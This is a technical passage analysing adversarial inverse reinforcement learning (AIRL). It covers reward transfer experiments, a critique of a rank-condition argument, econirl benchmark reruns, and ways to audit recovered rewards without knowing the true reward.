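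A STARC distance also holds only for the dynamics used to compute it. In the four-cell row, the stored advantage has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, because both rank all policies the same way under the original dynamics. If the two actions swap effects, the distance becomes 0.98 on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1. A test of whether a reward will transfer should therefore compute the distance with the new environment's dynamics.

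### The 2017 transfer tests

Fu and colleagues ran two transfer tests with five runs per method. They learned a reward in one environment, trained a new policy on it in a changed environment, and scored that policy on the true reward.

In the maze, a point agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. It consistently reached the goal only with state-only AIRL. With rewards that could depend on the action, it took the old route, which was now blocked.

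In the second test, Fu and colleagues changed the agent by shrinking and disabling the simulated ant's two front legs after it had learned to run. A new policy trained on the reward from state-only AIRL scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original ant scored −58.8, and both versions of the whole-trajectory method scored about −44.

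The disabled ant's gait is good evidence that the reward captured more than the expert's movements. The original ant ran sideways, whereas the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown.

The score is less impressive, at 41% of what the true reward achieved. The shortfall could come from errors in the reward or from a policy that trained badly on a good reward, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The task may also suit AIRL unusually well, because g was a linear function in these experiments. If the ant's state includes its forward speed, a linear reward can express "run forwards" almost exactly. The GAIL figure comes from moving the old policy to the disabled ant, not from training a new one on GAIL's discriminator, so it shows that copying fails there but doesn't test GAIL's reward.

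A transfer test needs that kind of control, which here means running the old policy in the new environment. If the old policy does well there, the test is too easy. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove an upper bound on how much the soft-optimal policy for a fixed reward can change when the transition probabilities change, and the bound goes to zero as the change in transition probabilities does. After a small enough change, the old policy is still nearly right, so even the advantage function, used as the reward, would pass the test.

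### PPO to recover the reward, SAC to reuse it

Later papers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the choice of policy optimiser. They recommend using on-policy PPO while AIRL recovers the reward and off-policy SAC to train the new policy afterwards.

They tested this on five changes: the original maze change, two moves to a more complicated maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. In every case, the combination performed nearly as well, averaged over five seeds, as SAC trained on the true reward. Using SAC during the recovery gave poor results whichever optimiser trained the new policy. Rewards saved at six different times late in training all transferred well, so the result didn't depend on a lucky stopping point.

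This conflicts with the maze rerun in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where state-only AIRL failed even in the training maze. AIRL's success probably depends on details of the set-up that differ between the two projects. The optimiser for the new policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same training procedure did well on the true reward, and the AIRL reward was far from the true one in EPIC distance.

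Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why SAC spoils reward recovery is weaker than their experiments. They prove that the recovered reward includes a term for the learner's entropy when the expert maximises plain reward and the learner maximises reward plus entropy. But AIRL assumes a soft-optimal expert, so the proof describes a mismatch between expert and learner. SAC does cause a different problem, because AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus and SAC adds a second one.

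The follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), argues instead that off-policy methods weight each update by the ratio of the current policy's action probability to the old one's, and that these ratios make training noisy. Standard SAC samples the next action from the current policy instead of using such ratios. A more direct possible cause is the log π term in the discriminator, which is inaccurate for actions from old policies.

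Anyone repeating the experiment should also check whether the new policy trains on g or on the discriminator's logit, f − log π, which still contains the old policy. The follow-up's algorithm, as written, uses the logit, though this may only be loose notation.

### Does their rank condition guarantee a correct reward?

Both papers also replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix. Suppose AIRL recovers r(s) + b(s) instead of the true reward r(s), and both lead to the same policy. As in Fu and colleagues' proof, the error b must then be a shaping term that is the same for every action:

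b(s) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′) − φ(s) for every action a.

Zhang and colleagues average this equation over the expert's actions, which gives (γP − I)φ = b, where P is now the expert's state-to-state transition matrix and I is the identity matrix. They let γ approach 1 and require P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The equation (P − I)φ = 0 then has only constant solutions. From this they conclude that φ is constant and the recovered reward is correct up to a constant.

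The conclusion doesn't follow, because setting the right-hand side to zero sets b to zero, which assumes that the recovered reward has no error. If b is not zero, a constant φ can't solve the equation, because P − I maps every constant to zero. When γ is below 1, the matrix γP − I always has full rank, so exactly one φ satisfies the averaged equation for each possible error b, and the equation can't rule out any error.

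The original equation rules out errors because it must hold for each action separately. Averaging removes that requirement. Cao and colleagues' condition keeps it because it compares the actions with each other.

The ring of four cells satisfies the new condition but not Cao and colleagues'. The expert can get from any cell to any other, which is enough to give P − I its required rank of 3, yet demonstrations from the ring don't determine the reward.

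The new condition can also fail in an environment where recovery is possible. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent stays in states 1 and 3 forever, and from state 2 it goes to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward. That is correct if state 2 has a single action that moves the agent at random. But if it has three actions, one leading to each state, and the expert chooses them equally often, φ must be equal in all three states, and the reward is determined up to a constant. The matrix P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

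The follow-up uses random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition nearly always holds in large environments. It draws each row of P at random, so that the agent can move from any state to every other, and proves that P − I then has one singular value of zero while all the others are close to 1. A singular value near zero would mean that the matrix nearly loses rank. It also allows for some obstacles, but mazes restrict movement much more. On a 30 × 30 grid where the agent steps to a random neighbouring cell, the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.003. More importantly, the rank condition doesn't guarantee a correct reward, so the result can't support AIRL's transferability.

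Even a valid condition guarantees the correct reward only when the data is perfect. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs two environments with two states each, in which actions have almost no effect. Together they satisfy the rank condition for learning from two experts, but both experts are also almost optimal under a wrong reward. A policy trained on that reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

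### Independent reruns by econirl

The econirl library publishes benchmark results for AIRL alongside other methods. Its *Gridworld navigation* study uses an 8 × 8 grid with 500 simulated agents, each observed for 20 steps, and is repeated three times. All agents start in the top left corner and walk to a goal in the bottom right. Policy error is the distance between the true and estimated action probabilities.

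| Method | Runs that passed the convergence check | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0 of 3 | 0.6152 |
| Neural maximum causal entropy IRL | 3 of 3 | 0.3986 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0 of 3 | 0.3632 |
| GLADIUS, a newer neural method | 3 of 3 | 0.2208 |
| Conditional choice probabilities | 3 of 3 | 0.0081 |
| Nested fixed point | 3 of 3 | 0.0004 |

An error of 0.6152 is very high, because a policy that chooses among the five actions at random has an error of 0.6 if the expert moves right and down about equally often.

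The last two methods, both from economics, recovered the policy almost exactly, so the demonstrations don't explain the failure. However, those methods could use the correct form of the reward, with only three unknown weights. The reward doesn't explain the failure either, because a state-only g could have produced the right policy. In a deterministic grid, a bonus of 10 for choosing a move that reaches the goal is equivalent, up to shaping, to a reward of 10/γ for being there, even though the bonus seems to violate AIRL's state-only assumption.

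The study is weak evidence about AIRL in general because it tests one implementation on one grid and doesn't state AIRL's training settings, and three runs can't show how much those settings matter. The convergence check can fail a run whose policy is accurate, but an error of 0.6152 rules that out here. Most importantly, the study doesn't score the recovered rewards, because choices on this grid don't determine the three weights separately. It shows that this AIRL run failed at imitation, which has to succeed before the theory guarantees anything about the reward.

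econirl's *Simulation Study* tests AIRL's assumptions more directly. One simulated environment has a state-only reward and matches the conditions in the 2017 paper. In the other, the reward depends on the action, and one of the actions is an exit with a known reward. AIRL failed every check in the second environment. econirl calls this a structural failure that tuning can't repair, because a state-only reward can't represent the differences between actions that drive the behaviour.

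That explanation is right for this environment but doesn't hold everywhere. In the four-cell row, where the expert is penalized for every attempt to move right, a state-only reward can still produce a policy that imitates the expert. AIRL would then pass a check of its policy despite recovering the wrong reward, which is more dangerous than an obvious failure.

### What can be tested without a known reward

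An auditor doesn't know the true reward, and so can't compute the recovered reward's EPIC distance to it or a policy's score on it. Several weaker tests are still possible.

**Retraining in the original environment** requires one more training run. If g is correct, a new policy trained on it from scratch should behave like the expert. Checking this needs only the demonstrations. The test would have shown that the AIRL rewards in the maze rerun were wrong. Passing is weak evidence that g is correct, because a policy trained on the advantage would also behave like the expert.

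**Predicting the expert's behaviour after a change** is the closest substitute for a transfer test. The auditor changes the environment, lets the expert adapt, and records new demonstrations, keeping them out of AIRL's training data. If the reward recovered from the original demonstrations is correct, a policy trained on it in the new environment should match the new demonstrations. This works for people, who replan when a road closes, but a trained program with a fixed policy may repeat its old actions.

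**A test with a known reward** checks the method rather than the reward recovered from the real expert. The auditor picks a plausible reward, trains an expert on it in the same environment, runs the whole procedure with the same settings, and measures the EPIC distance between the recovered reward and the chosen one. If the procedure can't recover the known reward, there is no reason to trust it with an unknown one. The test is less informative if the real expert has a different kind of reward from the one the auditor chose.

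EPIC can also compare recovered rewards with each other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting larger groups more. This helps only if the methods make different assumptions. If every run on the four-cell row assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the recovered rewards have an EPIC distance of 0 from each other but 0.19 from the true reward.

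All of these tests would probably miss a reward like Mirage, which is wrong only where neither the expert nor a typical learner goes. An auditor can search for such places by training policies to find the transitions where two recovered rewards disagree most. The auditor can then start the expert near those transitions and see what it does.
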